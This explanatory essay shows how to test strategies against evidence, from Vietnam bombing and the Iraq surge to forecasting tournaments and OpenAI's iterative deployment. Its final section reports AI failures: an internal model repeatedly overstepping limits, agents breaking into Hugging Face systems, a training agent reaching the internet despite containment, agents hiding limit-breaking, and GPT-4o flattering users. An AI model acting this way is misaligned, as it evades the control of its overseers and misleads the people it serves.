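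Gavin's counterfactual is not strong evidence, because it assumes the point in dispute, that American troops kept the peace. Under Fearon's rules, the principles that support a counterfactual should have some independent credibility. Gavin's real example, the American withdrawal from European affairs after 1919, is also open to objection, because the Depression and the absence of nuclear weapons made those years very different. He is more persuasive when he asks why no coalition formed against the United States, as Walt's own theory would have predicted. Russia and China have since built a partnership that may be the beginning of one, but it came late.

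Walt and Gavin both think that invading Iraq in 2003 was a disaster, but Walt attributes it to liberal hegemony and Gavin mainly to George W. Bush. One way to compare these explanations is to ask whether Al Gore would have invaded. Gore nearly won the 2000 election, so the counterfactual requires only a small change to history, and he shared much of the establishment's outlook. In September 2002 he spoke against rushing into war with Iraq. If he would have stayed out as president, the invasion is better evidence about Bush's judgement than about the strategy Bush inherited. However, Gore would have faced pressures in office that he did not face as a private citizen.

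## Evidence from statistical comparisons and natural experiments

With many cases instead of one, a researcher can count how often Y follows X and how often Y happens without X. But each case is reduced to a few numbers, someone has to decide what counts as a success, and the data may leave out a fact that a historian would think decisive.

A bigger problem is that governments do not choose at random where to try their strategies.

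### Selection effects

A *selection effect* is a distortion caused by how cases entered a comparison, or by how some of them came to receive the action. *Applying Method to Madness*, Blankshain and Stigler's guide to social science for national security officials, gives an example from the Second World War. Military researchers surveyed the damage on aircraft returning from combat and wanted to armour the parts with the most hits. A statistician realised that they were looking only at survivors. Aircraft hit in other places had not come back, so the undamaged parts needed the armour.

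Leaders may try a strategy where they expect it to work, which makes it look better than it is, or where everything else has failed, which makes it look worse. Suppose an air force can bomb any of 100 villages. In 50 of them, insurgents are strong and the chance of an attack next month is 60 per cent. In the 50 quiet ones, it is 10 per cent. The air force bombs 40 of the troubled villages and 5 of the quiet ones, and the bombing has no effect on attacks. Attacks will still follow in about 54 per cent of the bombed villages and 19 per cent of the others, so bombing will seem to have nearly tripled the risk.

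If an analyst knew which villages were troubled, comparing them only with each other would remove the false effect. But planners often act on rumours and hunches that nobody records. A natural experiment avoids this problem because an arbitrary rule determines which villages are chosen.

### Rounded scores and bombing in South Vietnam

Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, found such a rule in the American war in South Vietnam. From 1969, advisers answered 169 questions about the security, politics and economy of each hamlet. A computer turned the answers into 19 scores between 1 and 5, rounded each to the nearest whole number, and combined them into one grade from A (very secure) to E (very insecure). A score of 4.4999 became a 4, and 4.5001 became a 5. Air planners saw the final grade and used it, among other things, to decide where to bomb.

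The computer never printed or saved the unrounded scores, so Dell and Querubin rebuilt them from old data tapes and from probability tables they found in uncatalogued military papers. They could then compare 12,188 hamlets that had scored just above or just below a line between two grades. Scoring just below a line raised the share of months with air or artillery strikes near people's homes by 5.4 percentage points in the next quarter, compared with an average of 28 per cent.

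The two groups were very similar beforehand, including in how often the Viet Cong had attacked since 1964. During a trial of the system in 1969, when the computer calculated grades but officials did not circulate them, falling below a line made no difference to the bombing. The grade also had no detectable immediate effect on where ground troops, naval patrols or aid teams went. So the strikes probably caused the later differences between the groups. The table shows the estimated effect of going from no strikes to the average amount.

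| Outcome | Effect of average bombing | Average in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Village has an active Viet Cong guerrilla squad | +27 points | 38% |
| Viet Cong political organisation is active | +25 points | 25% |
| Viet Cong attack in a given month | +9 points | 16% |
| Local government collects taxes | −25 points | 70% |
| Residents have access to a primary school | −16 points | 88% |

The direction of these effects is better established than their size. Over the rest of the war, landing below a line changed the share of months with strikes by 4.4 percentage points, while the effects in the table are for a change of 26 points. Dell and Querubin therefore scaled up the observed differences about sixfold. Given their margin of error, the effect on guerrilla squads could be anywhere from about 5 to 49 points.

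Rolling Thunder was meant to change the minds of leaders in Hanoi, while the use of heavy firepower in South Vietnam was meant to defeat guerrillas there. General William DePuy summed up the second strategy as "more bombs, more shells, more napalm". Its supporters expected bombing to kill insurgents, break their morale and frighten villagers out of helping them. Dell and Querubin found that bombing a place instead increased insurgent activity there. The increase was not just fighters moving in from elsewhere, because villagers themselves manned the guerrilla squads.

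The results on taxes and schools count against Walt Rostow's further hope that force would convince peasants that the government was "the wave of the future". Dell and Querubin found no clear effect of bombing on hamlet populations, although the political scientist Samuel Huntington had expected heavy bombing to drive people into the cities, where the government could control them.

Simple comparisons of more-bombed and less-bombed hamlets give estimates similar to those from the natural experiment, so selection biased the results less in this case than one might fear. Dell and Querubin suggest that two opposite errors may have cancelled out, but researchers could not have relied on that without the natural experiment as a check.

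The comparison covers only hamlets where the grade affected the decision to bomb. If planners had good intelligence about an important target, they would have bombed it whatever its grade, and those strikes may have worked better. About four-fifths of the hamlets were also near the lines between A, B and C, so the results mostly concern fairly secure places. Dell and Querubin cite a different result from Chechnya, in Lyall's 2009 study. Russian gunners, often drunk, shelled villages there more or less at random, and insurgent attacks from the shelled villages fell substantially.

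Dell and Querubin also compared hamlets on either side of a boundary between two military regions. The US Army relied on firepower and large raids on one side, while the Marines on the other put small units into villages and paid for schools, roads and clinics. Hamlets just inside the Marines' region suffered fewer attacks, and people there thought better of the Americans and of their own government. This is weaker evidence, because there was only one boundary and the two services may have differed in other ways. It also cannot show which part of the Marines' approach mattered, or whether either approach was better than staying out.

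### The surge and the Awakening in Iraq

In the Iraq *surge* of 2007, about 30,000 American reinforcements arrived and General Petraeus moved troops out of large bases. No rounding rule determined where the soldiers went. Monthly civilian deaths fell from more than 1,700 in May to around 500 in December. Rumelt mainly credited the new tactics, but others credited the *Awakening*, in which Sunni tribes and former insurgents turned against al-Qaeda in Iraq. They formed armed groups called the Sons of Iraq, and the United States paid each fighter $300 a month. Some thought the killing had subsided because Sunnis and Shiites no longer lived side by side.

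Biddle, Friedman and Shapiro (2012), in *Testing the Surge*, divided the war into local cases, using records of 193,264 violent incidents and interviews with 70 coalition officers. They rejected the explanation that the violence had burned itself out, because Shiite militias in Baghdad usually cleared a mixed district and then attacked the Sunni district next door. They also doubted that the Awakening could have succeeded alone, because Sunni groups had tried to change sides at least four times between 2004 and 2006 and failed each time. One of these groups, the Anbar People's Council, broke up in January 2006 after al-Qaeda had killed almost half of its founding elders.

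"Testing the Surge" examined whether the surge would have been enough without the Awakening by comparing violence before and after the Sons of Iraq formed in 38 areas. If extra troops and new tactics were enough, violence should already have been falling fast before the groups formed. On average, it fell by 2.5% of its peak level per month in the three months before they formed and by 5.8% per month in the three months after. The trend improved in 24 of the 38 areas, and only three areas clearly supported the claim that the surge alone was enough. The paper estimated that, at the earlier pace, violence could have taken more than three years to fall to the same level, but the last surge brigade left in July 2008. It concluded that the surge and the Awakening had each needed the other.

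Biddle and colleagues tested whether protecting people reduced violence, and they acknowledged the test's limits. They did not try to separate the causes with a larger statistical model because nothing like chance had decided where troops or tactics went. Instead, they compared violence before and after the Sons of Iraq formed. In 19 areas violence was still rising when the groups formed, and it then fell in every one. Violence near a record high often falls whatever anyone does, so these declines are weaker evidence than they appear. The results were similar for periods of one to twelve months, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

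Hagan, Kaiser and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing the Synergy Thesis in Iraq*, objected that the sample contained only areas where the Sons of Iraq had formed, so it offered no comparison with places that had the surge but not the Awakening. They gave more credit to a ceasefire that Muqtada al-Sadr, the leader of the main Shiite militia, declared at the end of August 2007. Civilian deaths dropped from 2,390 that month to 1,287 in September. But Biddle and colleagues had already attributed the ceasefire to the surge and the Awakening, since Shiites needed the militia less once Sunni insurgents stopped attacking them. Total incidents had also begun to fall in May, so the ceasefire cannot be the whole explanation.

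*Assessing the Synergy Thesis in Iraq* also includes a letter from Jon Lindsay and Austin Long, who both worked in Anbar province during the surge. They argued that the Awakening had not needed the reinforcements. Near the border town of al-Qaim in 2005, a tribe had helped to drive out al-Qaeda when only one Marine battalion was responsible for the area. They also questioned the dates the test depends on. In Muqdadiyah, for example, the coalition reported a successful "neighborhood watch" in March 2007, eleven months before the date Biddle and colleagues used for the Sons of Iraq. If other dates are wrong too, the test counted some months as "before" that belong in "after".

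Minkov and Tikuisis (2017), in *Revisiting the 2007 Surge in Iraq*, re-examined the incident records, found that violence had generally peaked before the surge, and called the surge "an unnecessary gambit". An early peak would not prove that the surge was unnecessary, because violence could have stayed high without more troops. When the Sons of Iraq formed in the 38 areas, violence there still averaged 97 per cent of its late-2006 level.

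The case for the new tactics is stronger than the case for 30,000 more soldiers. Biddle and his colleagues agree with their critics from Anbar that American support mattered to Sunnis who changed sides, and that successful cooperation around Ramadi began in 2006, before the reinforcements arrived. They disagree about whether that cooperation could have spread across Iraq without the reinforcements.

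### Reconstruction money and insurgent attacks

American commanders in Iraq also spent money on local projects through the Commander's Emergency Response Program. *Can Hearts and Minds Be Bought?* (Berman, Shapiro and Felter, 2011) studies whether this spending reduced attacks. In the paper's theory, better services make civilians more willing to tell soldiers about insurgents, and insurgents find it harder to attack once civilians have identified them.

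Selection is a serious danger here because commanders spent the most where they expected violence, so a simple map would show spending and violence in the same places. Berman and colleagues used panel data, which follow the same places over time, to relate changes in spending to changes in violence. In their 2008 working paper, they reported that better services reduced insurgent violence, especially when projects were small and after the surge had begun. Blattman, in *Are Iraqi hearts and minds being bought?*, quotes an estimate from the early draft, based on $2.6 billion of spending. In that estimate, each extra dollar per resident was associated with 1.9 fewer incidents per 100,000 people, or roughly $50,000 for each attack prevented.

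This is evidence that services and violence are linked. It is weaker evidence for the mechanism, because the data covered attacks, spending and the character of each community, but not the tips themselves. The timing also has two possible explanations. Projects may work only when soldiers are close enough to protect people who give tips, which would fit the theory. Or spending after mid-2007 may have coincided with a decline in violence that had other causes, if the decline was steeper where the money was spent.

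Jacob Shapiro also co-wrote *Testing the Surge*, which found no evidence that uncommitted civilians had turned the war around by deciding to support the Iraqi government. Both findings can be true. Small projects may have prevented some attacks while far more stopped because insurgents changed sides.

Results from elsewhere are mixed. Dell and Querubin cite a randomised trial in Afghanistan in which aid improved security, but only in areas that were already fairly safe. They also cite evidence that insurgents may sabotage a project if they expect it to weaken their support, and that American food aid increases conflict.

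### Counting successful sanctions

Economic sanctions are meant to change a government's policy by making the existing one costly. The best-known count of how often they work is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott. Their 1990 edition covered 115 cases since 1914 and classed 40 of them, or 34 per cent, as successes. They gave each case two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the sanctioning country got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions had contributed, and counted it as a success if the product was 9 or more.

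In 1997 Robert Pape, who had compared the air campaigns, went through the same 40 successes and accepted only five.

| Pape's verdict on the 40 successes | Cases |
|---|---|
| Direct or indirect use of force settled the dispute | 18 |
| No evidence that the target made the concession | 8 |
| Not a case of economic sanctions, such as a trade dispute | 6 |
| Impossible to determine | 3 |
| Success for sanctions | 5 |

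That put the success rate below 5 per cent. Most of the gap came from different ideas of what sanctions are for. In the terms used for the student's exam, Pape asked whether sanctions are sufficient without force, so he could not count a case that force had settled. Hufbauer and his co-authors asked whether sanctions were one useful member of a set of causes, which could include force or covert action. A government choosing between sanctions and war needs Pape's answer, while one deciding whether to add sanctions to other pressure needs something closer to the original count.

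More cases would not settle the dispute over scoring. A 2007 edition with about 200 cases again reported a success rate of 34 per cent, but anyone who rejected the earlier scoring could reject the new scores for the same reasons. Judging how much the sanctions contributed also requires estimating what would have happened without them in each case, so the overall rate depends on many separate historical arguments.

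Selection may hide some of the successes of sanctions, because a list of imposed sanctions includes only the opponents stubborn enough to resist the threat. Suppose a country threatens sanctions in 100 disputes and its opponent gives in at once in 40 of them. The country imposes sanctions in the other 60 and wins six. The list will show a success rate of 10 per cent, although threatening sanctions and being ready to impose them worked in 46 of the 100 disputes.

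### From hamlets to the outcome of a war

Dell and Querubin could compare thousands of hamlets in South Vietnam, but the country as a whole was a single case. Researchers can therefore estimate a tactic's effect on the places where it was used much more easily than its effect on who wins the war.

One reason is that effects spill over. If bombing one hamlet pushes guerrillas into the next, comparing the two will make the tactic look better than it was, because the bombing made the second hamlet worse. Dell and Querubin looked for such effects within ten kilometres. They found few, and those mostly went in the same direction as the effects of being bombed. But a comparison between hamlets cannot detect an effect that reaches all of them equally. If news of the bombing angered or demoralised the whole country, hamlets above and below the line would have changed together.

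A tactic that works in one place may also be impossible to use everywhere. In late 2007 the coalition sent about 25,000 American and 50,000 Iraqi troops into parts of Diyala province, and violence fell steeply without help from the Sons of Iraq. But the operation used almost as many American soldiers as the entire surge had added. Biddle and colleagues calculated that troop density in these areas was more than three times the national average and could not have been sustained across Iraq. Opponents also adapt when a tactic is expanded. Insurgents may ignore one new clinic, but they have good reason to attack a national programme that is turning people against them.

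Even a nationwide fall in violence is only one step towards a political result. The Sons of Iraq made their agreements with American soldiers, and many of their leaders wanted the Americans to keep Iraqi government forces out of their areas. The killing could therefore decline without Sunnis and the Shiite-led government settling their dispute. Biddle and colleagues warned in 2012 that less violence did not make the war a success. Two years later Islamic State, which had grown out of al-Qaeda in Iraq, captured Mosul. The city's capture does not refute their finding about 2007, which concerned the fall in violence rather than its political result.

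Local evidence is more decisive when it is unfavorable to a strategy. If a strategy depends on villagers abandoning the insurgents after a bombing, and bombed villages produce more insurgents, the strategy is not working the way it was supposed to, and its supporters need another reason to expect victory. Favorable local results do not show whether the later steps in the strategy will also work.

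Dell and Querubin's result came more than forty years too late for the people running the war in Vietnam. The Americans had the grades, strike records and attack reports at the time, but nobody compared the hamlets on either side of the cutoffs between grades. A government that wants an answer while it can still change course usually has to plan the comparison before it acts.

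## Evidence from controlled experiments and forecasting tournaments

Nobody can randomly assign grand strategies to countries, but management researchers have run controlled experiments to test whether people do better when they treat their own strategies as hypotheses. Most participants were founders of small companies.

### Teaching founders to think like scientists

*A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision making* (Camuffo, Cordova and colleagues, 2020) reported the first trial, which involved 116 Italian start-ups. All the founders took ten training sessions on getting feedback from the market. Founders of 59 randomly chosen start-ups also learned to state a theory of why their business would work, derive predictions that could turn out false, and decide beforehand what result would make them change course. Founders of the other 57 used tools such as surveys and customer interviews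 however they liked.

VoxEU describes an Italian start-up that worked this way, Inkdome, whose founders planned a search engine for tattoo artists. They predicted that tattooed people use different artists, look for them online, spend a long time looking, and find all the information they need there. They interviewed 50 potential customers and would go ahead only if every prediction passed a 60 per cent threshold. The fourth prediction failed because people could not find out which artists were reliable. The founders dropped the search engine and, after more tests, developed an online service that helped people choose an artist. If they had only asked customers whether they liked the idea, they might never have learned which part of it was wrong.

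During the trial, 24 of the start-ups with the scientific training closed, compared with 20 in the control group. The trained start-ups made 26 *pivots*, or major changes of direction, compared with 12 in the control group. INSEAD Knowledge's *Is There a Scientific Formula For Start-up Success?* gives their average revenue as €7,800, against €900 for the control group. But only nine start-ups in one group and eight in the other earned any revenue, so one or two high earners could account for the gap.

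*A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) combined this trial with three later ones, for a total of 759 firms. The table shows the estimated effects of the scientific training. The last column is the probability of a revenue difference at least this large if the training had no effect.

| Trial | Firms | Share that closed | Pivots per firm | Revenue per firm | Probability |
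|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milan, 2016 | 116 | +3.5 points | +0.26 | +€10,799 | 0.13 |
| Milan, 2017 | 250 | +9.6 points | +0.01 | +€1,517 | 0.14 |
| Turin, 2018 | 132 | +15.8 points | −0.47 | +€3,254 | 0.03 |
| London, 2019 | 261 | +9.7 points | −0.04 | +€12,228 | 0.16 |
| All four | 759 | +9.8 points | −0.05 | +€6,999 | 0.03 |

The effect on closures is the best established. About a third of all the firms closed, and the training made closing more likely in every trial. The effect on revenue is less certain. It was in the same direction in every trial, but only the Turin difference is clear on its own. One firm earned €1.49 million, which adds about €3,900 to the average of whichever group it was in.

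The increase in pivots seen in the first trial did not recur in the other three. In the combined data, founders with the scientific training were 8.3 percentage points more likely to pivot exactly once and 3.7 percentage points less likely to pivot more than twice. Camuffo and colleagues suggest that a theory helps founders rank their ideas in advance, so they move to a good alternative sooner and then stop searching. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, so it still needs to be tested in a new trial.

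### Whether closing was the right decision

Closing a start-up can be a success if the idea behind it was bad. Gambardella (2018), in *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision-Making*, explained that better judgement should lead to more closures if most business ideas are bad, and to fewer if most are good. He expected more closures because about 84 per cent of American start-ups fail within seven years. But the training might instead have made founders too critical, so that they gave up good ideas as well as bad ones.

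Coali, Gambardella and Novelli (2024), in *Scientific decision-making, project selection and longer-term outcomes*, tested whether scientific training made founders too critical of their projects by following up 382 entrepreneurs from the second and third trials about five years later. By then the control group had closed more of its projects, so the training had mainly brought closures forward. The trained founders had also launched a higher proportion of their projects as ventures. The projects they dropped had attracted no more outside funding than those the control group dropped, and expert judges did not rate them significantly higher. This is fairly good evidence that the training did not make founders too critical, although the study could have missed a difference in quality.

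*Does a Theory-of-Value Add Value?* (Agarwal, Bacco and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in Tanzania that measured what a causal theory adds to testing. All 151 agricultural entrepreneurs were taught to test their assumptions, but only about half were also taught to start with a causal theory of how the business would create value. The theory group ended with higher revenue and profit. Seven businesses closed in one group and eight in the other, too few to show much either way. The main analysis left out four projects with very large sales, but three of these were in the theory group, so leaving them out probably did not create its advantage.

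More independent evidence would help. FORRT's *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*, an entry in a replication atlas, lists only one replication of the first trial, by Camuffo, Gambardella and Spina (2020). That replication is the combined paper, and several researchers worked on both studies. The registry entry that seems to describe the first trial dates from October 2020, after the results came out. *Insights from 132 Startups on the Real Driver of Success* (2026) reports that founders with the scientific training recruit more people with managerial and industry experience. The Turin trial also had 132 firms, so this may be a new analysis of that trial.

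Founders, like Howard Schultz with his first café, soon learn whether a guess was wrong and can usually try again, which governments often can't do. Even among firms, the researchers needed hundreds of cases to detect an effect on revenue. VoxEU also warns that the method could push people towards ideas that are easy to test and away from unlikely breakthroughs.

The threshold set in advance is the part most likely to carry over to governments, because it helped founders accept that an idea had failed, which Tetlock's experts found so hard to do. Whether it would work as well for officials is an open question.

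### Scoring forecasts

A government can't try hundreds of versions of a treaty, but its analysts can make hundreds of forecasts. Organisers of forecasting tournaments usually grade these with the *Brier score*, which measures the squared distance between the probabilities a forecaster gave and what happened. If she gives an event an 80 per cent chance and it happens, her score is:

(0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.08

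If a forecaster gives an event an 80 per cent chance and it does not happen, her score is 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.28. Zero is perfect, 2 is the worst possible score, and someone who always answers 50 per cent gets 0.5. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. If she believes the chance is 80 per cent, her expected score is 0.32 if she says so, and 0.40 if she exaggerates to 100 per cent or hedges to 60.

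In 2011 IARPA, a research agency for American intelligence, started a four-year forecasting tournament with about 500 questions on world affairs. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers and did much better than the competing research teams. The researchers randomly assigned some volunteers to work in teams and some to get about an hour of training in probability. Teamwork and training both improved accuracy, the training by roughly 10 per cent. The best 2 per cent of forecasters, whom Tetlock called *superforecasters*, mostly stayed ahead in later years, so their success was not just luck.

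Accuracy fell as forecasts extended further into the future, though more slowly for some people than for others. Superforecasters were more accurate 300 days before an event than ordinary volunteers were at 100 days. Few of the questions extended much beyond a year, and in Tetlock's 2005 study, experts' accuracy was close to chance at five years. The decline also depends on the subject. When Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts made up to 25 years ahead, specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes to borders.

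A good forecasting score is limited evidence about a strategy, because people can predict an event without knowing how to change it. For example, someone can predict dawn from a rooster's crow without being able to make the sun rise earlier.

### Forecasts that depend on a policy

*Conditional forecasts* seem to come closer to testing a strategy, because forecasters give one probability for an outcome if governments adopt a policy and another if they do not. The difference between the two probabilities can be a badly wrong estimate of the policy's effect, because the adoption of a policy is also evidence about the situation.

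In a made-up example, AI turns out to be either very dangerous or fairly manageable, and governments are much more likely to sign a safety treaty if it looks dangerous. The treaty halves the risk of catastrophe in both cases.

| | Dangerous (20% likely) | Manageable (80% likely) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that governments sign | 80% | 10% |
| Chance of catastrophe without the treaty | 30% | 2% |
| Chance of catastrophe with the treaty | 15% | 1% |

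An accurate forecaster would put the chance of catastrophe at about 10 per cent if governments sign the treaty and 3.5 per cent if they do not. The treaty seems to triple the danger because a world in which governments sign is probably a dangerous one. The same selection effect made bombing seem to cause attacks in the example of the 100 villages.

Organisers could instead ask forecasters what would happen if a coin toss decided whether governments signed. This is the right question for judging the policy, but organisers can score the answers only if a coin toss actually makes the decision. They can't fully score ordinary conditional forecasts either, because they see the result of signing or of not signing, but not both.

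### What would change minds about AI risk

Conditional forecasts are better suited to finding out what evidence would change someone's mind. The Forecasting Research Institute, which includes Tetlock, used them this way in April and May 2023. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

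The median estimate was 25 per cent among the worried group and 0.1 per cent among the sceptics. After eight weeks of reading and discussion, the figures were 20 and 0.12 per cent. Some of this small change had other causes, as three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates credited the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to pay to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

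The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who distrusted long theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a demonstration. The other side would be reassured by a negative finding, because years of progress would have passed without these abilities appearing.

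Apart from that, the two sides mostly wanted different evidence. The worried group cared most about progress in *alignment*, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. The sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and about AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Neither the near-term economic effects of AI nor its progress on many ordinary tasks seemed likely to move either side much. Both groups said they would learn a lot if their own peers changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* suggests this is probably because such a change would signal surprising new information.

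For a typical pair of opponents, answering the METR question was expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of roughly 5 per cent. This figure is an average over both possible answers, so one answer could move people much more. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a moderately informative crux with someone whose estimate of the risk starts at 25 per cent. She thinks a certain event has a 20 per cent chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, her estimate will fall to 6.2 per cent, and otherwise it will rise to 29.7. Weighted by their chances, these estimates must average 25 per cent, because if she expected the evidence to lower her estimate on average, she should already have lowered it.

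Several results pointing the same way might narrow the gap more than any single result would. The researchers could not estimate how much more, because they had not asked how the cruxes were related. They had also chosen people who disagreed strongly, and 22 participants are too few to represent everyone who studies AI. A later version of the study, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis*.

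In September 2025 the institute checked near-term forecasts from an earlier tournament it had run in the summer of 2022. The You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters had given only a 9.7 per cent probability to the results AI went on to achieve on standard tests. They had put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3 per cent, and specialists had put it at 8.6 per cent. Both groups were much too cautious, and the superforecasters, who had the best records in geopolitics, did worse.

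That counts against the sceptics' working assumption that the world usually changes slowly. It is weaker evidence about catastrophe, since someone can underestimate how fast AI will learn mathematics and still be right that it won't wipe out humanity. Most of the 2023 questions will have answers in 2030, but the institute leaves open how much to trust the more accurate side's forecasts for 2100.

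Governments may not need to wait for the two sides to agree. Several sceptics thought their own estimates were worryingly high, and one argued that a 1 per cent chance of losing most of humanity calls for the same response as a 25 per cent chance, because both are "too damn high". People who accept this argument can support the same precautions while disagreeing about the forecast, but they still need evidence that the precautions would work.

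## Iterative deployment: OpenAI's record as evidence

One precaution already has a public record. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, practises *iterative deployment*, which means releasing AI systems in gradual steps so that the company and the rest of society can learn from each before the next. The company set out its reasons in early 2025 in OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*. It had once expected artificial general intelligence, AI that can do nearly all human mental work, to arrive in one leap. A developer who expects a leap can only rehearse for it, by treating weak systems with far more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI now expects a series of steadily more useful systems. In that case, it argues, developers make the next system safe with what they "learn from the current system", and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". In the four-part form:

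*If OpenAI releases AI in gradual steps (X), then it will be able to keep much more powerful systems safe (Y), because each release exposes failures that developers and society can correct before the next (M), provided that the steps are small and the failures can be put right (C).*

OpenAI did not divide the claim any further, but it depends on at least five smaller ones.

| Claim | Result that would count against it |
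|---|---|
| Capabilities grow gradually | A new model can do something dangerous that the previous one could barely attempt |
| Failures appear at small scale first | The first sign of a problem is a serious incident |
| Lessons carry over to stronger systems | Developers fix a failure in one model, and the same kind of failure returns in the next |
| Society adapts in time | Dangerous abilities spread before anyone has prepared for them |
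| Release does not speed up competition by more than it teaches | Rivals rush out stronger systems faster than anyone learns to make them safe |

OpenAI's statement does not include a condition about competition, but the strategy needs one. If developers learn a year's worth of safety lessons from a release, but the release also brings dangerous systems forward by two years, it has done more harm than good.

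### GPT-2 and GPT-4o

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write a few coherent paragraphs, and withheld the full version for fear of misuse. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* that many academics called the fear overblown, and some suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI released a partial version and, months later, the whole model. In its 2025 statement the company cited GPT-2 as an example of the outsized caution its old view had encouraged.

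Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who took part in the discussions about GPT-2, objected to this account. He wrote that the release "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment, since OpenAI had released the model in stages and shared what it learned at each one. He added that nobody had based the decision on a belief that AI would advance in a leap. He feared that the new account set up a burden of proof under which a company would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger to hold a model back, and would otherwise "just keep shipping".

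The strategy predicted that if GPT-2 were a powerful tool for fraud or propaganda, signs would appear in the early stages, while OpenAI could still withhold the full model. No serious misuse appeared. Misuse that began only after the full release would have counted against releasing in stages. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, points out that the worries about GPT-2 look silly only in hindsight, and that a limited release is meant to check such worries while the developer can still switch the model off.

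The disagreement affects how to count the evidence. Brundage treats GPT-2 as an early success for iterative deployment, while OpenAI treats it as part of the approach that iterative deployment replaced. If a company classes its cautious releases as mistakes whenever nothing goes wrong, its record will seem to support moving faster.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew it within days because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Small-scale testing had not worked well. OpenAI had tried the update on a small share of users, who liked it, and released it even though some expert testers felt that the model's manner was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, and the problem became obvious only after the general release.

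The rest of the episode fits the strategy better. Users noticed the fault quickly, OpenAI could restore the old version, and it promised to test for flattery in future. This is decent evidence that release reveals faults a developer has not thought to look for. It also shows that the method relies heavily on faults being mild and easy to reverse, because a very large number of people had encountered this one by the time OpenAI understood it.

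### Failures inside the company in 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that an internal model built to work alone for long periods repeatedly overstepped its limits while staff were using it, and that the company's existing tests had missed these failures. Staff paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions over longer tasks, and built a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task instead of one action at a time. When they replayed some of the situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of its unwanted actions, and staff judged the rest to be low in severity. OpenAI then restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention. It concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment".

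This is the best evidence in OpenAI's favour. If the strategy was sound, limited use would expose failures that tests had missed, and it did. That prediction would have been wrong if staff had used the model for weeks without trouble and the same behaviour had then appeared among paying customers.

The evidence that the repairs worked is weaker. Replaying the situations that prompted the new safeguards is an easy test, because the safeguards were designed with those situations in mind. A few quiet weeks are encouraging, but the model was still in limited use and closely monitored. The episode also supports only internal deployment, not public release, since everyone who used the model worked at OpenAI. Mowshowitz distinguishes *closed* iterative deployment, in which the developer keeps control of the model, from the *open* kind, in which anyone can download it. He thinks developers can responsibly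 be much bolder with closed deployment, because they have better options if something goes wrong.

The same month, OpenAI agents in an internal cybersecurity test broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI and two independent research organisations published reports on the incident in August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

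Milder failures had come first. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) had already charted incidents by how far an AI agent knowingly exceeded its user's limits and how much it did to hide this. OpenAI had also seen its own long-running model overstep. So the claim that failures appear at small scale first held up. But the warnings did not prevent the larger failure, and learning from small failures is useful only if it happens in time to prevent larger ones.

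OpenAI explained the break-in partly as a problem of execution. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, it notes that it had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards to measure what they could do. The break-in therefore did not fairly test the safeguards that OpenAI had just added to its long-running model. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which models used tools. As with the American torpedoes of 1942, the idea may have been sound but incompletely applied.

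In response, the company paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it intended to release, kept its largest planned run on hold, and extended its monitoring. The monitoring now used about a fifth as much computing power as what it monitored. The company also reported new controls to keep higher-risk work off the internet even if one part of a system was compromised.

On 20 September an agent in a training run reached the live internet, which OpenAI had meant to prevent. The company stopped that run and then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. Training resumed on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

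This incident came closest to a proper test, because OpenAI had relied on a definite assumption that proved false. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI admitting that its *safety case*, the structured argument that a run was safe, "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". OpenAI had only begun to introduce some of its stricter requirements in August, so the incident does not show that the complete set would have failed. But it was a second containment failure within three months, after the company had made containment a priority.

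### How large the steps are

Gradual progress helps a developer only if each step between systems is small enough to learn from in the time available. Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best with very frequent releases and minor changes between them. He doubted that each new OpenAI system would always be so similar to the last.

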